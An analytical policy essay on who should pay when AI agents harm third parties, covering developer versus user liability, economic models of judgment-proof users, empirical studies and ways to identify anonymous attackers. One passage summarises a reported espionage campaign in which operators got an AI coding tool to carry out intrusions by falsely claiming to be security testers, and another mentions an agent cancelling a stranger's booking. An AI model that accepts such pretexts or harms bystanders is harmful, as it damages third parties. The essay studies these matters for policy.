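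The venture capital firm a16z starts from a standard principle in law and economics, that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. It admits that this seems to favour holding developers and deployers liable, because users cannot change a model's parameters or interface. But it argues that the available precautions are too crude. A company trying to reduce its risk almost to zero would refuse broad categories of requests or make every answer more generic, which would make the product worse for all its customers. The firm argues that start-ups would suffer most, since they cannot afford years of lawsuits, and that the result would be a "liability cartel" in which only a few rich companies can stay in the market.

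The firm proposes a presumption that users are liable for the outputs they prompt. A victim could overcome it if the developer was clearly responsible, for instance because it had intentionally designed the product for wrongdoing. The firm says this presumption would make it easier to publish open models. It also wants legislators to consider capping damages and setting a deadline for claims that runs from a product's release. It wants courts to abandon joint and several liability in AI cases.

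Together, these proposals would leave many third parties uncompensated. Without joint and several liability, a victim could collect only the developer's share of the loss if the user had no money. The presumption could make even that hard to obtain. The firm expects it to let developers win many cases at the motion-to-dismiss stage, before the two sides exchange evidence. Proof that a developer ignored a warning is usually in the developer's files, and a victim whose case ended that early would never see them.

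The point about start-ups is stronger, because a legal defence that costs $2 million is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue and fatal to one with $1 million. Damages, unlike defence costs, tend to grow with the number of people who use a product and the harm it does. Lawmakers could reduce the cost of going to court without reducing what a careless company owes.

### Advice, speech and reasonable care

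FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, worries more about what people will be able to ask. It relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people trusted a mushroom guide, ate mushrooms it described as safe and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher, holding that product liability applies to the physical book but not to the ideas in it. The court also worried that authors would stop writing about any subject that might lead to an injury, such as beekeeping.

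FIRE believes that liability would discourage AI developers even more. Unlike a newspaper, which can check every sentence before printing it, a developer cannot check every answer a model might give, so it would have to block whole subjects. FIRE expects the first questions blocked to include the practical ones people find most useful, such as which chemicals are safe for cleaning a bathroom. It cites a tracker of nearly 100 liability cases already brought against AI developers in the United States.

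The mushroom case is an imperfect match because the publisher was defending a book that somebody else had written, while a chatbot has no separate author for the victim to sue. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide declined, at an early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. FIRE itself accepts that an AI system that takes actions may raise different questions from one that provides information. Andrew's agent, for example, cancelled a stranger's booking without expressing an idea to anyone.

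FIRE's objection is also mainly to strict product liability, which it describes as making a developer pay for any harm that an alleged defect causes. Many American courts apply a narrower test to design defects, one close to negligence. Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball's AI policy newsletter, traces that test to an influential 1998 guide for judges.

*We need to be able to sue AI companies*, published in The Argument, answers the industry by pointing out that negligence law requires only reasonable care. During the dispute over SB 1047, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared models to electric motors, whose makers cannot guarantee that nobody will put one in a bomb. A negligence rule does not require that guarantee. The article adds that a consumer chatbot results from thousands of decisions about how it should behave, and that nearly everyone uses one through the company that built it and still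 controls it. In the magazine's poll, 79 per cent of respondents said that companies should definitely or probably be liable if people are harmed after following a chatbot's advice.

The Argument doesn't accept everything those voters want. If companies were liable for any medical advice, they would train their models not to give it, and some people would not be told in time to go to the emergency room. Even a negligence rule could have some of this effect, because a developer may have to pay when bad advice injures someone, but courts would not offset that against the lives its good advice saved. To avoid this, judges would have to consider the deaths that refusals cause, even though the people who died would not be part of the case.

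Uncertainty about the standard of care makes the problem worse. Ball says that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims against software developers because it is hard to say what reasonable care in software is. He considers a compromise in which companies or an independent body would write down best practices, and any developer that followed them would be protected. A start-up could still do things differently and insure itself against the risk. The compromise would make it safer for developers to serve lawful customers and cover harmless subjects, but it would also give whoever wrote the practices a good deal of power over their competitors.

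### Would immunity help small companies?

Even if liability favours large companies, immunity would not necessarily favour small ones. Immunity lets every developer pass some of its costs on to strangers, and the developer with the most users passes on the most. It also removes an advantage that a careful newcomer might have. A start-up whose agent never damaged other people's systems could charge businesses more if those businesses or their suppliers had to pay for such damage. Safety for third parties is difficult to sell when the only people liable are a few users who cannot pay.

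The history of Section 230 gives some reason to doubt that immunity from liability keeps a market open. The law protected websites of every size for more than two decades, during which, as Brookings describes, the internet changed from a large number of small sites into one dominated by a few enormous platforms. Immunity may have helped those platforms when they were small, and they may have grown for other reasons, such as people's wish to be where their friends are, but it did not prevent concentration. Big companies also eventually stopped resisting new liability. Facebook and the main internet lobby group endorsed a revised version of FOSTA in November 2017, when they were under heavy political pressure over Russian election interference, and the services that closed were mostly smaller ones.

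Ball himself doubts that AI developers can keep the freedom from lawsuits that software has long enjoyed. He would prefer contracts in which developers and their customers agree how to share the risk. A reader of his newsletter replied that such contracts do not help bystanders, and that leaving a bystander to pay for injuries caused by a careless developer is as much a policy choice as making the developer pay. The reader suggested making litigation cheaper, which would help injured people with little money as well as start-ups.

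## When is it better that the user alone pays?

a16z starts from the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. This principle comes from the American law professor Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the total of the harm from accidents and the cost of avoiding them. He called the party best placed to do this the "cheapest cost avoider".

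With AI, it is often unclear who is the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A developer can train an agent to ask before it deletes anything, and a user can refuse to give it the password. But a court doesn't always have to identify the cheapest cost avoider, because whoever is liable can pay someone else to prevent the harm. Buterin relies on this when he predicts that customers will push developers towards safer products, but it works only if those customers have enough to lose.

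### A safeguard that costs $5,000

Suppose an AI agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a stranger a $1 million loss. For $5,000 per customer, its developer can add a safeguard that cuts the chance to 0.5 per cent and the expected loss from $20,000 to $5,000. The user could get the same reduction by paying an employee $12,000 to check what the agent does, so the developer is the cheapest cost avoider.

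If the user is strictly liable and can pay the full $1 million, having the safeguard saves it $15,000 in expected damages. Competition between developers brings the safeguard's price down to about $5,000, so the user buys it. The developer, which is the right party to take the precaution, therefore takes it even though it owes the victim nothing.

A user with only $50,000 has less reason to buy the safeguard, because a court cannot collect more than the user has. The user's expected payment is $1,000 without the safeguard and $250 with it, so the safeguard would cost $5,000 and save the user $750. The user therefore runs the agent without it, and strangers bear the other $19,000 of the expected loss.

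Under *residual developer liability*, the user pays first and the developer pays whatever the user cannot. Here the developer would owe the $950,000 that the user cannot pay after an accident. Installing the safeguard would reduce the developer's expected payment from $19,000 to $4,750, a saving of $14,250, so the developer would install it.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard economic account of people like the second user. A person or firm is *judgment-proof* if it cannot fully pay the damages a court finds it owes. It pays nothing for losses beyond its assets and insurance, so it takes too little care and engages in too much risky activity. The user with $50,000 would run the unprotected agent for a benefit of only $3,000 a year, because that exceeds the $1,000 the user expects to pay in damages, although the expected harm is $20,000.

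A user can be judgment-proof without being poor. The $5,000 safeguard pays for itself only for users with at least $333,000 to lose, since 1.5 per cent of that sum is $5,000. Under negligence, the threshold would fall to $250,000 if courts regarded the safeguard as reasonable care, because a user who bought it would owe nothing for the accidents that still happened. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, adds that the comparison between the two rules depends on whether a precaution requires money or only effort. Whether a user is judgment-proof also depends on the size of the harm. A company worth $100 million can pay for this accident but not for a $10 billion one.

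### Hay and Spier's model

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, worked out the general case. They had in mind accidents, such as a lawnmower throwing a stone into a neighbour's eye, and also deliberate harm with products such as guns. In their model, manufacturers compete, buyers can see how safe a product is before they buy it, and liability is strict. Apart from other production costs, each unit costs society

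x + y + p(x, y) × d

where x is what the manufacturer spends on safety, y is what the consumer spends on care, p is the probability of an injury, which falls as either of them spends more, and d is the damage to the third party.

Hay and Spier find that consumers alone should be liable if they can pay for all the damage. Consumers then take the right amount of care, demand the right safety features and buy the product only if it is worth its full cost to everyone. Buterin's argument depends on this result.

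If consumers are all alike and none can pay in full, the best strict liability rule is the residual one. Consumers still take too little care, because they can lose only the assets they have, but the manufacturer now has a reason to make the product safe. It also raises its price to cover the damages it expects to pay. In the example, a competitive developer would add $9,750 to its price, with $5,000 for the safeguard and $4,750 for expected damages. With the $250 in damages that the user still expects to pay, the total is $10,000, the full cost of the safeguard and the remaining risk. The user who would gain only $3,000 from the agent stops using it.

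Hay and Spier would make the consumer pay first because buyers can see how safe a product is, but manufacturers cannot see or control how carefully buyers use it. If the developer paid the whole $1 million, the user would no longer have even $50,000 at stake as a reason to be careful. Hay and Spier contrast manufacturers with employers, who can supervise their staff and dismiss them. A company that hosts an AI model is somewhere between the two, while a developer that has published its model is much more like the maker of the lawnmower. The argument for charging the user first is therefore stronger for open models than for hosted ones.

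American courts are more likely to apply a negligence rule to developers than the strict liability rule in this model. In the example, the developer would still install the safeguard under negligence, because omitting it would mean $19,000 in expected damages. But once the safeguard was installed, the developer would owe nothing for the remaining accidents, so it would raise its price by $5,000 instead of $9,750. Someone who valued the agent at $7,000 a year would keep using it, even though its total cost to everyone is $10,000.

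The model also leaves out the cost of going to court. Hay and Spier say that suing manufacturers is practical only if consumers leave enough of the damages unpaid to justify the extra expense. An unpaid $950,000 would probably justify it. With a $3,000 loss, adding a second defendant and a second set of lawyers could easily cost more than the victim would recover.

### When users are not alike

Residual liability can do more harm than good if some users are much more dangerous than others and the manufacturer can't tell them apart. Hay and Spier show this with a product that costs $10 to make. Of its potential buyers, 99 per cent cause no harm and value it at $12.99. The other 1 per cent each cause $300 of harm, cannot pay for any of it, and value the product at $310.01.

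If only consumers are liable, the price is $10 and everybody buys. If the manufacturer is liable for what consumers cannot pay, it has to add the average harm of $3 to the price. The new price of $13 is one cent more than the harmless consumers will pay, so they leave. Only the dangerous 1 per cent remain, and the price rises to $310. They are still willing to pay that, so the rule prevents no injuries. Among 10,000 people, the total benefit after subtracting all costs falls from $29,602 to $1.

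Hay and Spier chose the numbers to produce this result, which depends on harmless users leaving first when the price rises. If dangerous users are more sensitive to price, residual liability always does better than user-only liability in their model. With AI agents, it is plausible that harmless users would leave first. A firm that lets an agent trade or send invoices unattended all night may gain far more from it than a student who uses it to tidy a calendar, and the firm's use is riskier. If both paid the same increase, the student would probably leave first.

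But customers do not all have to pay the same price. The host of a model can usually see whether a customer is drafting letters or giving an agent control of a bank account, and it can charge more for the second use. The more a developer knows about its customers, the less the harmless ones have to pay for harm the others cause. This is awkward for d/acc, because the knowledge that makes developer liability efficient comes from the monitoring that Buterin wants to avoid. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know how people use it and can't charge them more for riskier uses, so Hay and Spier's warning applies in full.

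Residual liability also causes a problem when customers differ in wealth. The developer raises its price to cover the damages it expects to pay for poorer customers. A customer who can pay for any harm doesn't want to buy that version, because it would pay for their harm through the price and for its own in court. Hay and Spier find that manufacturers would attract these wealthier customers with a second version that is safer than it needs to be, so safe that poorer customers would not pay for it. For AI, this might be a business version that asks for approval so often that it wastes its users' time.

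Hay and Spier prefer residual liability, despite this waste, if the share of customers who cannot pay is above a certain cut-off. Otherwise they prefer to leave liability with users. The cut-off depends on the product, and the model does not give a general figure for it.

### Can solvent customers discipline developers?

Buterin's reply about users who cannot pay wrongly relies on the average customer's wealth. Suppose nine out of ten customers have $50,000 and the tenth has $9.55 million. Their average wealth is $1 million, enough to pay for the accident in the example, but nine out of ten would refuse to buy the safeguard.

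His reply could still work if the developer sold everyone the same product, but Hay and Spier predict that the developer would not. In their model of a competitive market where only consumers are liable, firms sell safe products to solvent buyers and cheap, dangerous ones to insolvent buyers, because that is what each group wants.

Buterin's argument is stronger for software than for lawnmowers, because training a second model is expensive, while giving an existing safeguard to one more customer may cost almost nothing. If a bank pays for a model trained to check before it deletes files, the developer may well use the same model in its free app. Safeguards outside the model, such as activity logs, spending limits and approval screens, are easier to sell to business customers alone. Poorer users may also prefer to go without a safeguard that is a nuisance, even if it is free.

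Customers also have to know how risky the product is. Hay and Spier assume that they do, and acknowledge that user liability may not be efficient if consumers misjudge the risk. Suppose a wealthy user thinks the agent is ten times safer than it is, believing that the chance of an accident is 0.2 per cent and that the safeguard would cut it to 0.05 per cent. The safeguard then seems to be worth only $1,500, and the user doesn't buy it. Today's buyers of AI agents could easily be that wrong, since the agents are new and their developers frequently replace the models inside them. Residual developer liability would not correct this mistake, because a wealthy user can pay all the damages, leaving none for the developer. The developer would need to be liable in its own right for a defect or a misleading claim, or to publish figures that customers could check.

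Even well-informed customers with money can use contracts to shift the loss to someone else. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) lists some ways companies limit what an injured party can collect. They stay small, give risky work to small contractors, dissolve before claims arrive, or borrow from lenders who have a prior claim on their assets. A bank could hire a contractor with only $50,000 in assets to run the agent. American law generally does not make a client pay for an independent contractor's negligence. If a court treated the contractor as the user, the safeguard would again be worth only $750 to the contractor deciding whether to buy it.

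A contract between the developer and the user is less of a threat to the residual rule. The developer could require users to repay whatever it paid victims, but under this rule it pays only when the user has run out of money, so their promise would be worth very little.

Buterin's claim is therefore most convincing for a product sold mainly to businesses that run it themselves, understand how often it fails and could pay for the worst harm it is likely to cause. An accounting agent used by large firms might qualify, but a free general-purpose agent does not unless the developer gives all users the safeguards that its business customers paid for.

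### Pilots who could no longer sue

These predictions are hard to test because a change in liability normally affects makers and users at once. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found a case in which only the users could change much. "Moral hazard" is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. In 1994, after years of lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft, Congress barred product-liability claims over planes that were more than 18 years old and had fewer than 20 seats. The makers could do little about the safety of planes they had built so long before, but owners and pilots could still maintain them better or fly them more carefully.

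Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft, from a national register of more than 210,000, between 1982 and 2003. They compared older planes with younger ones before and after 1994, allowing for each plane's age, model and year built. After the right to sue ended, a plane's annual probability of an accident fell by about 11 per cent, from a base of 0.74 per cent. They found almost the same decline when they looked only at the years after 1994, when planes reached 18 at different times. When they repeated the test as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no decline.

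The exact size is less certain. A simpler adjustment for age gave 19 per cent, and a comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 gave about 15 per cent but was not statistically significant. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok gives 13.6 per cent, the figure from the 2012 journal version. Pilots' behaviour supports the explanation. They flew the exempt planes much less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans. Owners also retired some planes sooner, so part of the decline may come from less flying.

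This is good evidence that users respond to who bears the loss. It supports charging an AI user first, since users might become careless if the developer always paid. But much of the harm in a plane crash happens to the people on board, so even a pilot who couldn't pay damages has a reason to fly carefully. An AI user whose agent empties a stranger's bank account may lose nothing. Pilots also control far more of a flight than many users control of their agent's work.

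The study also doesn't show what would happen if makers were never liable. Manufacturers remained liable for a plane's first 18 years, which gave them a reason to design new planes safely, and Helland and Tabarrok deliberately studied planes whose design was already fixed. An AI developer may change its model several times a year. Exempting it from liability from the day of release would remove the incentive for safe design that the aircraft law kept.

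Liability on makers can also reduce safety by keeping old products in use. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that the liability expenses of small-aircraft makers rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. According to the paper, this cut sales of new planes by 90 per cent and left people flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Some people built their own planes, which crash more often. The recession of the early 1980s also hurt aircraft sales, so it probably explains part of the estimated effect. The comparison with AI is closest for open-weight models. A host can switch off an outdated model, but people could keep running old open models, with their flaws, if liability made new ones rare.

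### Oil companies that had to buy bonds

Boomhower tested the other half of the theory, that companies take more risks when they cannot be made to pay. Texas has thousands of small oil and gas producers. Before 2001, many of them could go bankrupt and leave the state to deal with their unplugged wells, which can pollute groundwater. A law passed that year extended a bond requirement to all producers. Most small firms met it by paying an insurer, which promised to cover the state's costs if the firm disappeared. Firms with poor safety records or weak finances could expect to pay more.

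Each firm had to comply with the bond requirement when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied, so Boomhower could compare firms that already had a bond with firms that did not yet need one. About 6 per cent of producers left the industry immediately, which raised the usual rate of exit by almost 70 per cent. Boomhower reports in *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* that 28 per cent of the smallest fifth of firms left that year, up from 16.5 per cent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at about 7 per cent.

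After the law passed, firms going out of business abandoned 65 per cent fewer wells for each lease (the right to drill on a piece of land) they operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25 per cent. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by 69 per cent in Texas, or by 51 per cent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The figures for violations and blowouts are less secure than those for exits, because they compare Texas before and after the law, and other things could have changed in that time. But violations fell among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), as Shavell's theory predicts. A price change or a general improvement in drilling would probably have affected both groups.

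*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) also found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The improvement therefore came partly from careless firms leaving and partly from remaining firms taking more care. AI policy could have the same mixed effect, and whether people welcomed it would depend on how they felt about an industry with fewer small companies.

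For AI, the Texas study is stronger evidence about the problem than about residual developer liability as a solution. Texas made well operators buy cover, but a closer parallel would be making the manufacturers of drilling equipment pay what bankrupt operators owed. The state also had a list of every operator and a good idea of what it costs to plug a well. No one has such a list of AI agent users, and insurers have few past accidents from which to estimate what an agent might do.

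The bonds did not solve the problem permanently, either. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, May 2026) put the state's bill for cleaning up abandoned wells at a record $202 million. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) describes one way companies still escape the cost. Owners across the United States often sell wells that bring in little money, and these are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. The wells produce about as much after the sale, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. The bank that hires a contractor to run its agent uses the same manoeuvre, which appears to be common in the oil industry.

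### Developers who cannot pay

Hay and Spier assume that manufacturers have deep pockets. This assumption is reasonable for the largest AI companies if the damage is $1 million, but not for a start-up or a university group. If the developer is one of these, residual liability transfers the unpaid damages from one judgment-proof party to another.

Suppose a start-up has $2 million in assets and 1,000 customers like the user with $50,000. Without the safeguard, it should expect 20 accidents a year and $19 million in damages that its customers cannot pay. With the safeguard, it should expect five accidents and $4.75 million in unpaid damages, which would still probably bankrupt it. Installing the safeguard for everyone would cost $5 million and only somewhat improve the start-up's chance of survival.

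A developer that expects to go bankrupt might do well in the meantime, because it doesn't have to add anything to its price for liability, while one that expects to pay its debts has to add $9,750. For the user with $50,000, the agent and its risks cost $1,000 a year from the developer that expects to go bankrupt and $10,000 from the other. Many such users would choose the cheaper one, so the rule would send the users least able to pay to the developers least able to pay. Boomhower describes the same advantage in oil, where the ability to avoid liability makes financially weak firms cheaper to run and gives companies a reason to stay small.

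This complicates a16z's prediction that liability would leave the market to a few rich companies. The cost of defending lawsuits favours rich companies, but damages can favour a small company that has no assets to lose. Which effect is larger would depend on how often victims sue. Lawyers have little reason to sue a start-up with no assets, so it may avoid even the defence costs that a16z fears.

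A court could look for someone else with money, such as the company that rents computers to the start-up. But it would then have to decide which suppliers should pay, a difficulty Hay and Spier raise at the end of their article. They ask whether the fertiliser supplier, the service station that sold the diesel fuel and the truck rental company should all have had to pay for the 168 deaths in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Their model has only one manufacturer, so they cannot use it to answer this question.

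Legislators could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance before they release a model. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such requirements can improve decisions about risk, but can also exclude people with few assets whose activities would have been worth allowing. For example, they would stop a university group with no money from releasing a harmless model.

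## Can liability deter users who intend harm and hide who they are?

Liability can make a user who causes harm by accident, like the one who skipped the $5,000 safeguard, buy a safer agent or check its work, and that user still gets most of the benefit. A fraudster wants the victim's money, and there is no safer version of the fraud. Liability can therefore deter intentional harm only if it is large and likely enough to make the fraudster give up the whole plan.

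### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose an offender cares only about money and expects to gain G from a crime. The sanction is S, and p is the chance of actually having to bear it. The threat works if

p × S > G

If a crime gains the user $10,000 and the sanction is $500,000, deterrence fails when the chance of being sanctioned is below 2 per cent. At 1 per cent, the expected sanction is $5,000, half the gain. A user pays damages only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the user, wins in court and collects the money. If each step succeeds half the time, the chance of all four succeeding is only about 6 per cent.

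Ordinary damages are a weak threat because they only equal the victim's loss. Fraudsters who risk only having to repay the $10,000 they stole will profit on average unless they are certain to lose in court. *Punitive damages*, which exceed the victim's loss and serve to punish or deter, can raise the sanction. But the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. At that limit the fraudster would owe $100,000 in total, and the chance of having to pay would need to exceed 10 per cent to make the fraud unprofitable. Most of a $500,000 sanction would therefore have to come from criminal law, as a fine or as a prison term that the offender would pay an equivalent amount to avoid.

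Damages of any size will fail to deter some attackers, such as those who are judgment-proof because they have already spent the proceeds and own almost nothing else. The threat of prison may still deter them.

Another is the attacker whom a state protects, because p is then close to zero and multiplying it by a larger sanction changes little. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* gives the example of Dmitry Khoroshev, whom American prosecutors indicted in 2024 as the alleged administrator of LockBit, a group that took more than $500 million from over 2,500 victims using ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Investigators believe he is still in Russia.

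Finally, some attackers expect to die. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) mentions the man who used ChatGPT while planning to blow up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself at the scene. Victims can sue a dead attacker's estate, but the threat of a suit deters only attackers who care what their heirs will receive.

### How often the police find the attacker

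Official figures from England and Wales suggest that p is very low. In the year to March 2025, the authorities recorded 55,576 offences under the Computer Misuse Act, which covers hacking, and police charged or summonsed suspects for 61, or about 0.11 per cent. For fraud, the figures were 1,225,778 offences and 5,530 charges or summonses, or about 0.45 per cent. At the fraud rate, a $500,000 sanction has an expected cost of about $2,250, less than a quarter of the $10,000 gain.

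These percentages are rough. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* explains that officials cannot link each fraud or hacking offence to its outcome, so some charges are for crimes from earlier years. Some agencies that lead investigations also don't have to report their results. But most cases never come close to a charge, because the national fraud bureau sends local forces only those with a workable lead, about 4 per cent that year. For crimes such as theft and violence, 6.3 per cent led to a charge or summons, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). That edition has no newer figures for fraud or hacking because the police were moving to a new reporting system.

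Germany's figures look much better. *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime*, the annual report of the federal criminal police office (BKA), covers 126,034 cases in 2025 in which the offender acted inside Germany. Police cleared 31.4 per cent of them. They cleared only 2.0 per cent of another 207,888 cases, in which the offender was abroad or in an unknown place. This division is partly circular, because a case can end up in the second group when the police have failed to find anyone. The clearance rate for both groups together is about 13 per cent.

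German police need only know the name of at least one suspect to count a case as cleared. If roughly one named suspect in six went on to bear the full $500,000 sanction, p would be just above the 2 per cent threshold. But the gain is often larger than $10,000. Among German ransomware victims who told the police whether they had paid, 7 per cent had, and the average payment was $456,335. An average gain of about $32,000 per attack would raise the threshold to more than 6 per cent.

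The best-known American estimate is that 0.3 per cent of reported cybercrimes lead to an arrest. Eoyang, Peters and colleagues reached it in *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 report for the think tank Third Way, by comparing fewer than 1,000 arrests in 2016 with the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's internet crime centre received that year. Allowing for victims who never complain, they put the rate nearer 0.05 per cent. These figures are rough, because most of the arrests were for hacking while the complaints covered all kinds of internet crime, and because they had to estimate the FBI's own arrests from earlier years. TechTarget reports that complaints have since passed one million a year. Federal courts sentenced 2,590 people for crimes involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web in the eight years to 2021.

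All these figures count crimes, and one arrest can end a long series of them, but this adds less deterrence than it seems to. If each fraud carries a 2 per cent risk of arrest, the fraudster commits 50 on average before being caught, and by then has made $500,000, as much as the sanction takes away. The figures also cover arrests, charges and suspects, not damages. A victim who sues needs less proof than a prosecutor but cannot search a house or ask a foreign police force for help, so the chance of collecting money from an anonymous attacker is probably lower still.

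### An attacker known by its accounts

A company that hosts an AI model can see activity that the police cannot. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps.

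The operators had told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and working with the authorities. Its report names no individual. It also does not explain how the company connected the accounts to the Chinese state, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

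If one of the targets had tried to sue the user, a court could have ordered Anthropic to hand over what it knew about the accounts, such as payment details and internet addresses. If the attribution is right, this information would have led at best to people whom no American court could force to pay. Identity checks at sign-up would probably have made little difference, because a government can supply false papers or a front company.

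Anthropic stopped the operation by monitoring account activity, but only after some break-ins had succeeded. Closing an account interrupts an attacker but hardly punishes them, since opening another costs little compared with the value of stolen secrets. Anthropic now seems to track attackers by code name routinely. It published another misuse report in September 2026, which Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, indexes under 37 such names.

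### The decentralist's dilemma

User liability conflicts with Buterin's wish to limit identity checks and surveillance, because a victim cannot sue a user without identifying them. With a hosted model, the victim would probably rely on an identity check for the user's name, logs for evidence of what the user did, and a traceable payment account for damages. If the law doesn't require companies to collect this information, people planning a crime will choose the services that collect the least.

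Krook, who writes about criminal law, describes an "unknown user" who hides behind a proxy server or a shell company, or runs an open model that needs no account. Without logs, a court cannot tell whether this user ordered the crime or the agent went beyond its instructions. The lack of logs also protects the developer, because the victim cannot show that the model misbehaved.

Keeping logs also reduces the privacy of other users. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI, a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat records that it would otherwise have deleted. Krook treats the case as a precedent for stopping suspects from destroying evidence, but the order also covered the conversations of a great many people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

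The dilemma is less severe if the victim can learn the user's name after the harm and nobody needs to know it before then. American courts already let a victim sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then demand records that might identify the defendant. The difficulty is ensuring that those records exist without letting companies and officials browse them.

### Ways to hold anonymous users to account

Passers-by cannot tell from a car's number plate who owns it, but the police can look it up. A similar system could work for AI. An organisation separate from the provider could check a person's identity once and issue a credential. The provider would see a pseudonym and a proof that the credential was valid, and only a court order would reveal the name. Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst described in 1991, are a suitable cryptographic tool. They prove that some member of a group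 signed a message, and allow the signer to be identified later if there is a dispute.

This should appeal to supporters of d/acc. Buterin welcomes government ID systems based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else, though his liability proposal does not mention them. Several bodies could share the power to reveal a name, so that none could abuse it alone. Buterin suggests a similar arrangement for industrial AI hardware, which would stop running unless three international bodies signed their approval every week.

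Pseudonymous credentials would hide honest users' identities from a curious provider, or from a thief who stole its customer database. If each person could get only one, a banned user would find it harder to come back. But the credentials would not stop someone who stole or rented one, or a state that can issue passports under false names. An issuer would have to decide which countries' courts to obey, and a repressive government could use a court order to unmask a dissident. Even when a fraudster is identified, the victim cannot collect damages if the fraudster has no assets.

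A user can post a deposit or bond without giving a name, and loses it if someone proves that the account caused harm. Suppose investigators can trace half of all frauds to the account responsible. A $500 deposit then creates an expected loss of $250, enough to discourage spam or the opening of accounts in bulk. To outweigh a $10,000 gain, the deposit would have to exceed $20,000. At 5 per cent interest, tying up that much would cost each honest user $1,000 a year, and many would have to leave. The Texas oil firms could pay an insurer to issue their bonds, but an insurer that has to recover its losses from a user will want to know who the user is.

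Insured accounts would do more for victims. The provider would see only proof that the user had cover, and the insurer would keep the personal details. But liability policies usually exclude deliberate harm, so legislators would have to make the insurer pay the victim first and then seek repayment from the user. British law on drivers comes close to this. In *Hardy v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (1964), the Court of Appeal made the motor insurers' compensation fund pay a man whom a driver had deliberately injured. Such a scheme would compensate victims but barely deter a fraudster without assets, and insurers would have the same reasons as a liable developer to screen customers.

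A narrower rule would leave sign-up unchanged and give the provider duties once it knew of a particular abuse, through its own monitoring or a victim's report. The provider would then have to suspend the account, preserve the remaining records and warn people at risk, much as Anthropic says it did with GTG-1002. Other users could stay anonymous. The rule would not protect the first victims, and an attacker could return under another account. A provider might also avoid looking for abuse, as some websites did after FOSTA, so the rule would have to require providers to accept and answer reports. Whether a provider that ignored reports should pay damages for the crime itself is a separate question.

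Of the four, duties triggered by known abuse intrude least on honest users' privacy, and pseudonymous credentials do the most to make a later lawsuit possible. A provider could combine them by asking for a credential only from customers who want unusually dangerous capabilities, so people using a chatbot to write letters would never need one.

### When the model runs on the attacker's own machine

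None of these measures reaches a person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, because no provider is there to suspend an account, keep logs or hold a deposit. Registering downloads would achieve little, because people can pass copies on. The police would have to rely on traces left in the victim's systems, the route of the stolen money or an accomplice who talks. They already investigate most cybercrime without records from an AI company, so the English and German figures are a reasonable first guess at the risk such a user faces.

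Identity checks could move from the model to the places where an agent acts. Krook discusses a protocol under which an agent must identify itself and its owner before a platform lets it in. A bank could require this no matter where the model was running. But a criminal's agent can pretend to be a human visitor or break in without logging on. To catch agents posing as humans, the bank would have to check its human visitors too, and the surveillance that AI companies had avoided would spread to other websites.

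If governments cannot make attackers more likely to be caught, they can try to reduce what attackers gain. Police from ten countries took down the servers of the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, and according to TechTarget, ransom payments to the group fell by 79 per cent in the following months. Better backups and more secure software also make attacks less profitable. Because these defences work even when nobody knows who the attackers are or which model they used, they matter more than lawsuits against attackers whom no court can reach.

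### People with something to lose

Most people who might be tempted to misuse AI are not spies or members of a ransomware gang. A company that tells an agent to copy a rival's customer database has an address and a bank account, and the rival will probably suspect it. If the company expects to make $200,000 and sees a 20 per cent chance of a $3 million judgment, the expected cost of $600,000 exceeds the gain, so it should drop the idea.

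Professionals may also lose their jobs and licences, but that doesn't stop all of them. In April 2026, two American cybersecurity professionals, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, each received four years in prison for using ransomware against American victims. But unlike Khoroshev, they were within reach of the courts.

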